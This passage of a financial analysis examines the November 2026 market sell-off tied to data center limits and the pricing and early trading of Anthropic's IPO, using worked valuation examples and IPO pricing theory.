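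### From a construction ban to a chipmaker's profits

Most of the analysts whom reporters quoted blamed the election. They argued that when a state or town bans or delays a data center, the developer has to find other land and apply again for power and permits, so the building opens later or not at all. With nowhere to put AI chips, its operator orders fewer of them. The chipmaker then sells less than investors expected, and its profit falls proportionally more than its sales because some of its costs are fixed. Share prices reflect expected profits, so they can fall long before orders do.

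UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30% of the US data center capacity expected to open in 2028. They did not forecast that companies would lose this capacity, and a delay costs a chipmaker far less than a cancellation.

Suppose a chipmaker earns half its profit from US data centers, and 30% of that profit always arrives a year late. To an investor who wants a 10% yearly return, profit that arrives a year late is worth about 9% less, so the delay would lower the chipmaker's value by about 1.4%. If developers never built the delayed data centers, the chipmaker would lose 15% of its profit, even before counting fixed costs.

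The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chipmakers' shares, fell 12% on 5 November. If the election was the only cause, investors must have feared lasting cancellations, but there was little evidence of any. Ehsan pointed out that no hyperscaler had cut its spending plan. Morgan Stanley expected delays and tougher rules, especially in the states, but thought the broader rise in AI spending would continue.

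### Other explanations

David Bahnsen of the investment firm The Bahnsen Group blamed share prices that he thought were unrealistically high. Micron's shares had tripled in 2026 and Sandisk's had quadrupled, and both fell more than Nvidia's. High prices can explain why a fall is large, but they had been high for months, so they don't explain why it came that Thursday. This explanation therefore works best together with the election, as a reason why modest bad news caused such a large fall.

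The chipmaker Qualcomm had published its results the evening before. Its profit and revenue beat estimates, but its sales of smartphone chips did not. It forecast earnings of $2.25 a share for the next quarter, while analysts expected $2.27. Its shares fell 9.5%. A forecast 1% below expectations, from a company that depends mainly on phones, can't explain much of the fall in AI chipmakers.

Some funds may also have had to sell. Suppose a fund owns $100 of shares, $60 of it bought with borrowed money, and its lender requires the fund's own stake to be at least 35% of the shares' value. If the shares fall 12%, to $88, the fund's stake shrinks to $28, or 32%. To get back to 35%, the fund has to sell $8 of shares and repay part of the loan. If many funds do this at once, prices fall further and more funds have to sell.

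There is little evidence that AI funds were forced to sell. A blog post, *Nasdaq 100 crashes through low as AI funds unwind* (Mark, 2026), describes them selling but does not establish that they had to. Investors traded a record of about $80 billion of QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100. High volume means that many investors wanted to change their holdings quickly, some by selling and others by buying.

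Oil prices explain the rally better than the fall. Brent rose a little over 2% on the morning of 5 November, to around $97, after a much larger drop earlier in the week. That rise is unlikely to have made investors sell Nvidia but keep Apple.

Two Federal Reserve officials hinted that day at further interest rate increases, but the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell to 4.84%, its lowest in two months. Lower yields usually help technology stocks, but investors were evidently moving money from shares to bonds because they were worried about shares.

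### What one day's prices can prove

Ehsan described the cause of the fall as a matter of interpretation, because no company had announced anything that would account for a drop of this size. A closing price records a trade but not the traders' reasons, so reporters have to get explanations from people who may not have traded at all.

A market move after an election can easily have another cause. Stevenson recalled that the Nasdaq Composite rose 7.35% two days after the November 2022 midterms. Investors were reacting to an inflation report published that morning.

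The order of events in 2026 also fits poorly with the political explanation. Investors knew the main results by the morning of 4 November, yet the Composite rose 1.4% that day and fell only on the next. Shares in Amazon, Meta and Google first rose and then fell on the prospect of limits on data centers. Because the same explanation fits both movements, neither is strong evidence for it.

Comparing stocks over both days gives better evidence. Chipmakers and data center builders fell on 4 November, when most other stocks rose, and fell hardest on 5 November. A general fear about the economy or interest rates would not have produced that pattern. But the stocks most exposed to construction limits were also among those that had risen most, so the pattern fits both the political explanation and the one about high prices.

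Much of the decline came before the vote. The Composite lost 3,285 points between 6 October and 5 November, 57% of them by the close on 4 November. CoreWeave's shares had fallen by at least half since the record, and by at least 44% before their 10% drop on 5 November. The election results probably set off that day's selling, but they can't have caused the longer decline, which began with doubts about spending and debt.

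### The weeks that followed

The Composite now had to rise 13.5% to return to its record. Keith Lerner of Truist Advisory Services considered the week's moves a knee-jerk reaction and thought technology stocks were becoming more attractive to long-term investors, but Bahnsen still found them far too expensive.

AI stocks had not made a lasting recovery by the time Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November. The Composite fell another 0.8% on 11 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Close Lower as Nasdaq Leads Declines Across Major Indexes* (2026). On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, the market tumbled again as AI stocks kept falling on worries that their boom might be over, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026). The selling did not ease until 25 November, when stocks recovered most of their steep early losses,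 according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026).

### Anthropic's own political warnings

In its S-1 of 26 October, eight days before the vote, Anthropic had warned investors mainly about a different political threat. Its positions on AI safety and regulation, it wrote, could expose it to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, Stanciuc, 2026). It said this could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and visa decisions. Anthropic did not name Trump, who had mocked Amodei in September, and said it expected to keep speaking out on AI policy.

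Anthropic's most serious dispute was with the Pentagon. The company had refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, which could include mass surveillance within the US and fully autonomous weapons. In February, Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War labeled the company a "supply-chain risk". A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protections because of the dispute, and lists possible nationalization among the political risks in the filing.

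Those warnings mostly concern a Republican administration that dislikes Anthropic's views. Voters on 3 November objected to data centers, regardless of who uses them. A Democratic Congress could ease Anthropic's problem with the administration, but Democratic governors could worsen the one over data centers.

Limits on data center construction would affect Anthropic mainly through its suppliers. If a project were blocked, Anthropic would avoid some payments, since it generally pays suppliers as they deliver, and a shortage of computing power would also hold back its competitors. But Anthropic was already buying expensive short-term computing power in the third quarter, and a $1.5 trillion valuation depends on years of rapid growth. If its data centers opened late, it would lose some of the sales that justify that valuation.

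## What investors said against a $1.5 trillion valuation

The stock market fell on 5 November, five days before the earliest date Anthropic could begin its roadshow. By the end of the next day, the Wall Street Journal, Reuters and Bloomberg had each reported that prospective buyers objected to the price, the timing or both.

### Three reports in two days

The Wall Street Journal was the first to report investors' objections, on 5 November. Three major investors who planned to buy shares told the paper that Anthropic would have to accept a valuation below $1.5 trillion, and one of them suggested a figure closer to $1 trillion, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic IPO faces valuation cut after $2.5 trillion rout*. Investors also suggested that Anthropic could sell fewer shares or wait for a better market.

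Reuters followed on the morning of 6 November with a report mainly about timing. Its four sources were familiar with investors' discussions but may not have been investors themselves. They said potential buyers doubted the roadshow could begin the following week, and that some saw $1.5 trillion as the high end of expectations, as BNN Bloomberg reported. They thought Anthropic might have to offer a bigger discount but didn't name a lower valuation.

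On 6 November, Bloomberg cited one person who said that some potential investors were discussing a valuation of $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, according to a Chinese account of the report, 凤凰网's *AI抛售潮冲击Anthropic IPO，潜在估值预期下调至1.2万亿—1.3万亿美元* (2026). After the October briefing, investors had given the underwriters figures of $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion.

The three reports may have fewer than eight sources between them, because the same person may have spoken to more than one reporter. 凤凰网 also quotes several investors and strategists by name. The table converts the figures from both named and anonymous sources into share prices, using Cape Fear Advisors' fully diluted count of 18.14 billion shares.

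| Who | Valuation | Price per share |
|---|---|---|
| Max Kettner, HSBC | below $1 trillion | below $55 |
| One of the Journal's three investors | near $1 trillion | about $55 |
| David Rainville, Sycomore Asset Management | $1.2 trillion | $66 |
| Investors in Bloomberg's report | $1.2–1.3 trillion | $66–72 |
| Michael Alfaro, Gallo Partners | $1.3–1.4 trillion | $72–77 |
| Stephan Kemper, BNP Paribas Wealth Management | $1.28–1.5 trillion | $70–83 |

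Kettner, a strategist, said a valuation below $1 trillion would be safer for investors. Rainville said Anthropic should have no trouble finding buyers at $1.2 trillion, though it might also find them at a higher valuation. Alfaro named his range before the market fell on 5 November, so that day's losses can't have been his reason.

The Jerusalem Post treated the investor's figure of $1 trillion as a cut of about a third from $1.5 trillion, which assumes that both figures use the same share count. The investor may have been counting only issued shares, in which case $1 trillion is about $76 a share, close to the top of the range that Anthropic published on 10 November. Reporters sometimes mix the two counts. *Anthropic targets valuation around $1T in blockbuster AI IPO, below initial expectation* (Sorace, 2026) compared the earlier $1.5 trillion with $1.02 trillion, the value of the issued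 shares at the top of the published range. This comparison implies a reduction of 32%, but the reduction is about 6% when both figures use the same share count.

### Cheaper shares elsewhere

The simplest objection was that other AI companies had become cheaper. An investor could now buy more Nvidia or Microsoft stock for the same money. If Anthropic's price stayed the same, its shares became a worse bargain even though nothing had changed at the company.

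On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite closed 11.9% below its record. The same percentage fall would take Anthropic's valuation from $1.5 trillion to about $1.32 trillion, just above Bloomberg's range of $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion. The market's fall therefore seems to explain nearly all of the reduction.

But the calculation counts part of the fall twice. Investors were already discussing $1.5 trillion in mid-October, when the index was about 3% below its record, and they presumably took that 3% into account. The next table shows how much the result depends on the index and starting date.

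| Fall up to the close on 5 November | Size | $1.5 trillion becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 since 6 October | 14.7% | $1.28 trillion |
| Nasdaq Composite since 6 October | 11.9% | $1.32 trillion |
| Nasdaq Composite since 15 October | about 9% | $1.36 trillion |
| Nasdaq Composite on 5 November alone | 5.5% | $1.42 trillion |

The fall since mid-October is the fairest comparison, and it supports a valuation of about $1.36 trillion. Investors needed a further reason to reach Bloomberg's range, such as the larger losses of companies that depend on AI. A fall like Nvidia's, which was about 27% since early October, would bring Anthropic down to $1.1 trillion, close to the lowest figure in the Journal's report. But Nvidia is a poor guide because part of its decline followed newspaper revelations about its chief executive that had nothing to do with Anthropic.

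*The AI industry's week from hell* (Basu and Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq rebounded sharply after 5 November, but AI stocks were falling again within days. This weakened the obvious reply to investors' doubts, that prices might recover. Alexandre Baradez of the brokerage IG thought a listing could be better timed after a bubble had deflated than before, but that is a reason to buy at a reduced price, so it did little to help Anthropic defend $1.5 trillion.

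### The blank space for October

Anthropic left its October revenue blank in its 2 November filing. Two of Reuters' four sources said investors were waiting for the figure to see whether growth had picked up after the slow summer. The figure mattered because small changes in the assumed growth rate can move the valuation by hundreds of billions of dollars.

The Journal's report partly answered these doubts by citing a person familiar with the figures, who said that Anthropic's run-rate revenue had exceeded $80 billion at the end of October, up from September. The claim was accurate, as Basu and Berkowitz put October's annualized revenue at $81 billion on 11 November. Until then, investors had reason to be cautious, because someone who knows an unpublished revenue figure is probably close to the company or its banks and may want a higher price.

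That was 19% above the third quarter's annualized $68 billion. How much of the increase came in October depends on what Anthropic's earlier figure of $65 billion for July measured. If both figures are one month's revenue times twelve, September's run rate was about $71 billion and revenue grew by about 14% in October. If both measure the pace on the last day of the month, the run rate was about $77 billion at the end of September and grew by 5% in October. Revenue needed to grow by about 11% a month in November and December for the run rate to reach the $100 billion that investors had expected by the end of the year.

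The October figure ruled out a collapse in sales but did not clearly show that growth had recovered. It did make $1.5 trillion easier to defend, because buyers at that valuation would pay 18.5 times run-rate revenue, less than the about 20 times that private investors had paid in May. At $1.25 trillion, the middle of Bloomberg's range, they would pay a little over 15 times.

### Whether Anthropic needed the money

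Reuters' sources also thought buyers could demand a discount because Anthropic needed capital. They pointed to its history of quarterly losses and its large commitments to partners.

Anthropic did not have to sell shares in November. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion, about twice what its spending commitments required over the following 12 months. The Jerusalem Post called this sum cash, but it included short-term investments and unused credit. The quarterly losses were also a weak argument that Anthropic needed to sell then, because most of the net loss used no cash. Its larger commitments in later years are a better reason to think it would eventually need more capital.

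One of the prospective investors cited by the Journal suggested raising about $80 billion instead of $100 billion. The investor said Anthropic would still have more than $200 billion afterwards. This fits the reported balance of $146.6 billion, which an $80 billion raise would bring to about $227 billion.

Reuters reported that delaying the offering would probably increase concern about the health of the whole AI industry, including the suppliers Anthropic depends on. Some of them were already in trouble. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's and SpaceX's debt against default had reached record levels, and Microsoft had tightened its oversight of some smaller cloud companies' data center projects, according to *Anthropic IPO Valuation Talks Drop to $1.3 Trillion*. SpaceX was one of Anthropic's largest suppliers, so Anthropic might receive some of its capacity late if a delay made lenders more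 nervous.

Companies sometimes wait weeks or months after publishing their S-1 to add another quarter's results. Waiting for full-year accounts would have moved Anthropic's offering into 2027, when OpenAI also planned to list and would be looking for many of the same buyers.

### Buyers with fresh losses

The Jerusalem Post described another risk of waiting. Even if technology stocks recovered, institutions that had just lost money on them might hesitate to put large sums into another AI company.

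Some of this effect is arithmetic. A fund with $50 billion that wants to put 2% of its assets into Anthropic orders $1 billion of shares. If the fund loses 12% of its value, its order falls to $880 million. A 12% drop across all orders would matter little to a popular offering.

Risk limits can reduce orders much more. Many funds set their holdings partly by how widely prices swing, and cut them when the swings grow. The VIX, which measures the swings traders expect in the S&P 500, had risen to its highest level since April 2025. If expected swings doubled, a fund that aims to keep its risk constant would have to halve its shareholdings, even if its manager liked Anthropic as much as before. Client withdrawals after a bad month have a similar effect.

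The market lost about $2.5 trillion in value on 5 November, but investors as a group did not lose that much cash, because each buyer's payment went to a seller. They still had money to buy a new stock. Rick Meckler of Cherry Lane Investments thought they would, because AI companies would be part of the future and investors were still interested in them.

Google, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC were among Anthropic's cornerstone investors, who commit in advance to buying shares in the offering, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation*. The partners' $26 billion made the offering less dependent on funds that had recently lost money, but it is weak evidence that the price was fair, since companies that supply Anthropic also profit from what it spends.

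### Finding buyers for $100 billion

No company had raised $100 billion in an IPO. SpaceX set the record in June with $75 billion, which rose to $86.2 billion with the overallotment, an option to sell extra shares that banks typically use when the price rises in early trading, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic would have sought 16% more than that only five months later.

A larger offering can lower the share price because the banks have to accept lower bids to sell more shares. In the earlier order book example, the company could sell 10 million shares at $22. To sell 15 million, it would have to lower the price to $20 for everyone, because investors willing to pay $22 or more wanted only 12 million shares.

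Buyers also remembered that SpaceX's stock had surged after its listing and then fallen below its offering price within weeks. Kettner told Bloomberg that a repeat was the last thing the market needed, and that trading after the sale mattered more than a headline about a trillion-dollar IPO. A low offering price makes such a fall less likely but doesn't prevent one. The chipmaker Cerebras and the design software company Figma started with cautious terms and enlarged their offerings as demand grew, but by November both stocks were below their offering prices.

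Anthropic responded to the objection about size by seeking less money from the public. The terms of 10 November set a maximum of $64.4 billion, about a third less than $100 billion. With the $26 billion from partners, Anthropic could still raise up to about $90 billion before costs.

Accepting a lower valuation would also have cost Anthropic's existing owners relatively little, because the company was selling only a small part of itself. If Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion but raised $80 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the buyers would get shares worth $96 billion. The existing owners would lose $16 billion, or about 1% of the company, although the reported valuation would be 17% lower. They could afford that loss if the lower price prevented a failed offering.

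### Why buyers hide what they would pay

These objections could all have been sincere, but investors who wanted Anthropic's shares would also have had reason to push for a lower price. A fund that hopes to buy 10 million shares saves $110 million if the price is $72 instead of $83. It risks almost nothing by complaining anonymously to a reporter and can still place a large order the following week.

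The economists Lawrence Benveniste and Paul Spindt analyzed this problem in *How Investment Bankers Determine the Offer Price and Allocation of New Issues* (1989). Large investors often know things about demand and value that the banks don't. If the banks simply raised the price whenever an investor showed enthusiasm, investors would learn to hide it. In the model, the banks therefore have to reward investors who reveal their interest honestly by selling them shares at a discount.

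Suppose a fund's research shows that a new stock is worth $80 a share. The bank knows only that it is worth either $70 or $80, and plans to charge whatever the fund reports. If the fund tells the truth, it pays $80 a share and gains nothing, but if it reports $70 and receives 1 million shares, it gains $10 million.

Now suppose the bank changes the rule, so that a fund that reports $80 gets 5 million shares at $77 and one that reports $70 gets 1 million at $70. A fund whose research points to $80 gains $3 on each of 5 million shares, or $15 million, by reporting honestly, compared with $10 million if it reports $70. A fund whose research points to $70 would lose $7 a share on 5 million shares by reporting $80. The company receives $3 a share less than the full value, but $7 more than if the first fund had hidden its opinion.

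The bank could save that $3 by giving no shares to anyone who reports $70. But when demand is actually weak, it needs those investors to take the shares, so it can't credibly threaten to exclude them all. It can still threaten to leave a dishonest fund out of later offerings, and this threat is stronger when the bank manages many sales that investors want to join. Anthropic's offering had 22 banks, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, and few large funds would want a bad reputation with all of them before OpenAI's listing.

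These rewards apply to what investors tell the banks. A fund that complains anonymously to a newspaper doesn't lose any shares for it, and the roadshow had not yet begun. An investor willing to pay $90 and one unwilling to pay more than $70 would both have had reason to call $83 too expensive. The reports of early November are therefore weak evidence of what buyers would pay, even if every quotation was accurate.

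Bankers may also pass along low figures. If investors expect a modest price, more of them place orders, and the banks can raise the price later. The banks want more orders than there are shares so that they can choose buyers who will keep the stock. Alfaro said Anthropic needed a target of $1.3 trillion to $1.4 trillion to build a high-quality order book.

The change in investors' figures is more informative than the figures themselves. Prospective buyers had the same reason to understate their demand in October as in November, yet their valuation range fell about 14%, from $1.4–1.5 trillion to $1.2–1.3 trillion. Some had very probably become less willing to pay, though a falling market also gave them a better excuse to ask for a discount.

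Anthropic's published range of $70 to $78 a share implies a valuation of $1.27 trillion to $1.41 trillion on the diluted share count. The low end was within the range Bloomberg had reported four days earlier, and the high end was above nearly every figure investors had named.

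## How the offering was priced and how the shares have traded

On 10 November, four days after Reuters reported doubts about the timing, Anthropic (2026) announced that its roadshow had begun. It did not postpone the offering or cut its valuation to $1 trillion. The offering comprised 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, including about 24 million from existing stockholders. The banks would have 30 days to buy up to 123.75 million more shares, or 15% of the offering.

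### What the price range implied

The night before, banks received a version of the filing with slightly different terms, about 867 million shares at $70 to $80, according to a Reuters report that Parekh (2026) summarized in *Anthropic Puts a Price on Its IPO*. Within hours, Anthropic said the pricing details were inaccurate but didn't say what was wrong with them. The final terms lowered the maximum size of the offering from $69.3 billion to $64.4 billion. Even the earlier maximum was below SpaceX's record of $75 billion, contrary to a theory Parekh mentions that the first version looked set to beat it. Anthropic may have become more cautious overnight, or someone may have sent the wrong draft.

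Dividing the final valuation of $1.5 trillion by the final price of $83 gives about 18.1 billion shares, in line with Cape Fear Advisors' fully diluted count. By that count, the price range implied a valuation of $1.27 trillion to $1.41 trillion. Parekh's figures, $1.26 trillion and $1.4 trillion, are slightly lower, probably because Anthropic then planned to sell 155 million fewer shares than it eventually sold.

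EconoTimes' *Anthropic Sets Preliminary $70-to-$78 IPO Range, Targets $1.02 Trillion Valuation* (2026) put the valuation below the $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion that Bloomberg's source had mentioned, but only because it counted issued shares alone. On a diluted share count, most of the price range implied a valuation above Bloomberg's figures.

The middle of the range, $74, implies a valuation of $1.34 trillion, close to the $1.36 trillion that the Nasdaq Composite's fall since mid-October would justify. Anthropic and its banks had therefore accepted the argument that its shares should be cheaper because other technology shares were, but not the lower valuations of around $1 trillion.

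### The October revenue figure

The 10 November filing also gave Anthropic's run-rate revenue, a figure investors had been waiting for. It was about $81 billion at the end of October, up from roughly $71 billion in late September (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*).

The September figure was more useful news than the October one, which had already reached the press, because it showed that revenue had grown by 14% in October, not 5%. If July's run rate of $65 billion was that month's revenue times twelve, revenue had grown by only about 4.5% a month in August and September.

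Growth of 14% a month comes to about 48% a quarter, roughly the third quarter's rate. It also exceeded the 11% a month that Anthropic now needed to meet investors' year-end expectations. One good month does not prove that growth will last, but it supports Mowshowitz's view that the summer dip was temporary.

Parekh calculated that buyers would pay about 17 times run-rate revenue at $1.4 trillion and a little under 16 times at the bottom of the range, roughly half the multiple implied by the $2 trillion valuation in August.

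### Selling shares in a nervous market

Investors had little else to encourage them during the roadshow. On 17 November, the day before Anthropic set its price, the Associated Press story *Anthropic forges ahead with its IPO even as AI fears mount* (ABC News, 2026) described fears of an AI bubble, rising financing costs and Democrats' promises to crack down on the industry. Georgia, like Texas, had just elected a Democratic governor who opposed new data centers. Nvidia's shares had fallen 4% the previous day after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, abruptly left, and the S&P 500 had fallen for a third straight day.

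Share prices were also swinging widely. CoreWeave rose 25% on 11 November after encouraging results and lost 7% the next day.

There were precedents for a late postponement. The ticket seller StubHub and the payments company Klarna both delayed their offerings during the market turmoil of April 2025, and the Australian data center company Firmus called off its offering in October 2026. But the Associated Press also gave reasons to hurry. Nearly 400 companies went public in the US in 2021 but only 71 in 2022, so a company that waits for a better market may lose its buyers. The newly elected Democrats would not take office until January. And borrowing, the main alternative to selling shares, had become more expensive.

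The result also mattered to other AI companies. Oreskovic wrote that Wall Street was watching the sale as a barometer of the industry's health. If buyers had paid less than $70 for the fastest-growing large AI company, investors would have had a reason to lower their estimates for its suppliers and for OpenAI. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei in October that the offering could bring volatility and risk into the financial system, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026).

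### A higher price for more shares

On 18 November Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 a share, 6% above the top of the range and 12% above its midpoint. It also raised the number of shares from 825 million to 980 million. The banks' option to buy extra shares grew with the offering, and they had used all of it by the time the sale closed two days later.

| | Shares | Amount at $83 |
|---|---|---|
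| Sold by Anthropic | 956 million | $79.4 billion |
| Sold by existing stockholders | 24 million | $2.0 billion |
| Sold by Anthropic under the banks' option | 147 million | $12.2 billion |
| Sold by Anthropic to seven business partners | 313 million | $26.0 billion |
| Total | 1,440 million | $119.5 billion |

The first two rows add up to the $81.3 billion that most news reports give as the size of the offering. Anthropic itself received about $117.6 billion before fees. Together with the cash, short-term investments and unused credit it had at the end of September, that comes to about $264 billion, almost four times its spending commitments for the following 12 months.

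Anthropic raised both the number of shares and the price, although selling more shares usually means accepting a lower price. The banks must therefore have received far more orders at high prices than they had expected eight days earlier. They needed orders for at least 1.127 billion shares at $83 or more to fill the $93.5 billion public part of the sale. Investors who had warned that $100 billion would be too much for the market were describing a sale not much larger than this one.

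The final valuation of about $1.51 trillion no longer included a discount for the events of early November. It was slightly above the range of $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion that investors had given the banks after the October briefing. Of the investors and strategists who had estimated the company's value in early November, only Stephan Kemper of BNP Paribas Wealth Management had gone as high as $1.5 trillion.

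### What changed between 6 and 18 November

The valuation rose by about 21% in 12 days from $1.25 trillion, the middle of Bloomberg's range on 6 November. A stock market recovery did not cause the rise. Major US indexes fell to seven-month lows on 19 November. If the Nasdaq Composite was among them, it closed that day below its 5 November level. Since it lost 2.3% on the 19th, it would have been at most about 2.4% above that level when Anthropic set its price.

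The filed revenue figures are the best-documented change. By the method used earlier for 2028 revenue, raising the assumed growth rate by three percentage points a quarter increases the valuation by a fifth. October's growth could easily have persuaded investors to make that change. But no investor has publicly given this as the reason for a larger order, and part of the news was already public on 5 November.

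Anthropic also made the sale easier to fill by initially asking the public for less money than investors had expected and by lining up its seven partners in advance. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors, and that demand was strong. The usual share is 5% to 10%, according to Parekh. Individuals have little influence over the price because each orders too few shares for the banks to negotiate with. A large allocation to them therefore weakens the bargaining position of funds holding out for a discount.

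Two further developments may have helped, though nobody has shown that they did. Claude Fable 5.2 returned Anthropic to first place in Artificial Analysis' ranking on 9 November. The next day, Anthropic added to its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI, which Nolan describes as roughly a doubling of the pace. Anthropic presented this as a safety risk, but an investor could also take it as a sign that much better products were coming.

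The last explanation is that investors' opinions changed less than their statements did. Funds that had complained to newspapers now had to place orders, and a low bid could have left them without shares. If many funds had been hiding their interest, the price would have risen this way even without good news. The revenue figures and the end of the bluffing probably both contributed, but the public evidence is not enough to separate their effects. The banks may also have set the price range low to attract orders.

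### Why shares priced above their range tend to rise

In Benveniste and Spindt's model, the banks discount the shares to reward investors who reveal strong demand, so the price should rise when trading begins.

Kathleen Weiss Hanley tested this in *The Underpricing of Initial Public Offerings and the Partial Adjustment Phenomenon* (1993), using more than 1,400 US offerings from the 1980s. On the first day, shares priced above the range rose by about 21% on average, those priced within it by 10%, and those priced below it by less than 1%. Companies that priced above the range were also more likely to sell extra shares, as Anthropic did.

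Anthropic's first day fits this pattern well. The shares closed at $97.17, up 17%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). That was about $23 above the middle of the price range, and the banks had raised the offering price by $9, or 39% of that difference. At the closing price, buyers in the public offering had a paper gain of about $16 billion. Anthropic could have raised most of that by charging $97, if the banks could have sold every share at that price.

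Hanley's averages hide wide differences between companies, and the 1980s sample includes no company of Anthropic's size. The first closing price is also a questionable measure of what a stock is worth. If Anthropic's shares had first closed at the price they touched a week later, there would have been no first-day gain.

### The first two weeks of trading

The table gives the main prices since the range, with valuations on the count of 18.14 billion shares.

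| | Share price | Valuation | Compared with $83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, 10 November | $70–78 | $1.27–1.41 trillion | −16% to −6% |
| Offering price, 18 November | $83.00 | $1.51 trillion | |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $2.02 trillion | +34% |
| Highest price, 19 November | $114.99 | $2.09 trillion | +39% |
| Close, 19 November | $97.17 | $1.76 trillion | +17% |
| Lowest price, week of 23 November | $73.85 | $1.34 trillion | −11% |
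| Close, 30 November | $106.45 | $1.93 trillion | +28% |
| Highest price, 3 December | $123.18 | $2.23 trillion | +48% |

The opening price and the day's high come from CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares fell from $111.50 to about $97 within half an hour, a 13% loss for people who bought at the first trade.

One possible reason for the early fall is that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares that day with no lock-up, as Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. Dina also reported that the investment bank Needham recommended the stock with a price target of $150, which would value the company at about $2.7 trillion. Needham was not one of the 22 banks that managed the offering, so it had no fee at stake.

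Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their debut, but other AI companies did not benefit. The Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3% that day, and Asian markets lost up to 4% early the next day. Bob O'Donnell of TECHnalysis Research told The Guardian that the listing was an important step in reassuring investors but only a beginning. Some funds may have sold other technology stocks to pay for their Anthropic shares, though nobody has published evidence of this. Sam Altman of OpenAI, which was planning its own offering, told Semafor that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply.

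Technology stocks kept falling the following week, and Anthropic's shares dropped to $73.85, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), a digest of reports from CNBC and others. That price is almost exactly the middle of the original range, so for a short time public investors valued Anthropic much as the prospective buyers had in early November.

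The banks probably could no longer slow such a fall in their usual way. In most offerings, they initially sell 15% more shares than the basic amount. If the price then drops, they buy those shares back in the market, which supports the price. If it rises, they buy the shares from the company under their option instead. Anthropic's banks had used the whole option by 20 November, so they no longer had a reason to buy when the price fell below $83.

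The shares recovered just as fast. According to CNBC, 30 November was the second session in a row in which they gained more than 10%. They closed that day at $106.45, which implies closes of about $92 one session earlier and no more than about $83.50 the session before that.

### The pause of 30 November

On the morning of 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The company would use the time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values. It could extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei said no particular incident had caused the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

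Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. The company would wait 14 days after finishing a significantly more powerful model before using it to help develop the next one. Amodei wanted the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

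Despite all this, the shares opened about 7% higher and closed up 16%, which added roughly $265 billion to the company's value. The rise may seem surprising, because shareholders had just bought into a company whose valuation depends on rapid growth, and they cannot overrule its managers.

A six-week delay costs little by itself. If all of Anthropic's future profits arrived six weeks late, an investor who wants a 10% yearly return would value the company about 1.1% lower. That is around $18 billion at the previous closing price, and the company's market value often moved by more than that in an hour. The cost would be much higher if a competitor used the time to win customers permanently. But Anthropic had released a top-ranked model three weeks earlier, and computing power not used for training can serve customers in the meantime.

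Some investors may have welcomed the pause, because a company that slows down voluntarily may be less likely to face harsh regulation or a serious accident. AI safety groups had been pressuring Anthropic, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day of its listing.

However, the pause probably does not explain the whole gain. The shares had already risen by more than 10% in the session before the announcement, and on the day of the announcement more than half of the increase came after the opening. Over the weekend, people in the industry had also spread rumors that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Investors may have bought the shares because such a result, if true, would suggest very capable models. The safest conclusion is that the pause did not frighten shareholders.

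### A new record in December

The shares reached $123.18 on 3 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). The company was again worth more than the $2 trillion its backers had hoped for in the summer.

Valuations of Anthropic reported that day differed by more than $600 billion. ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) reported almost $2.2 trillion at $122.14 a share, and 第一财经's *Anthropic涨超7% 股价创上市以来新高* (2026) reported $1.57 trillion at $119.90. These figures imply 18 billion and 13.1 billion shares respectively, so the French site was using the diluted share count and the Chinese site was counting only issued shares.

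Part of the December rise may have had little to do with Anthropic's business. The company was about to join the Nasdaq 100, and *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026), a German market report, expected that this could push the price up further. Funds that track the index have to buy a stock when it joins, whatever the price, and other investors often buy first to sell to them. Only about 9% of all issued shares came from the public offering, and that scarcity may have kept the price up while lock-ups lasted.

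### Comparison with SpaceX

SpaceX's offering in June is the only one of similar size. The table uses the $1.77 trillion valuation that Oreskovic gives for SpaceX, which may be based on a slightly different way of counting shares than Anthropic's valuation.

| | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Raised before the banks' option | $75 billion | $81.3 billion |
| Raised with the option | $86.2 billion | $93.5 billion |
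| Valuation at the offering price | $1.77 trillion | $1.51 trillion |
| Part of the company sold to the public | 4.9% | 6.2% |

Anthropic raised about 8% more in a worse market and at a valuation about 15% lower, so it had to sell a larger stake.

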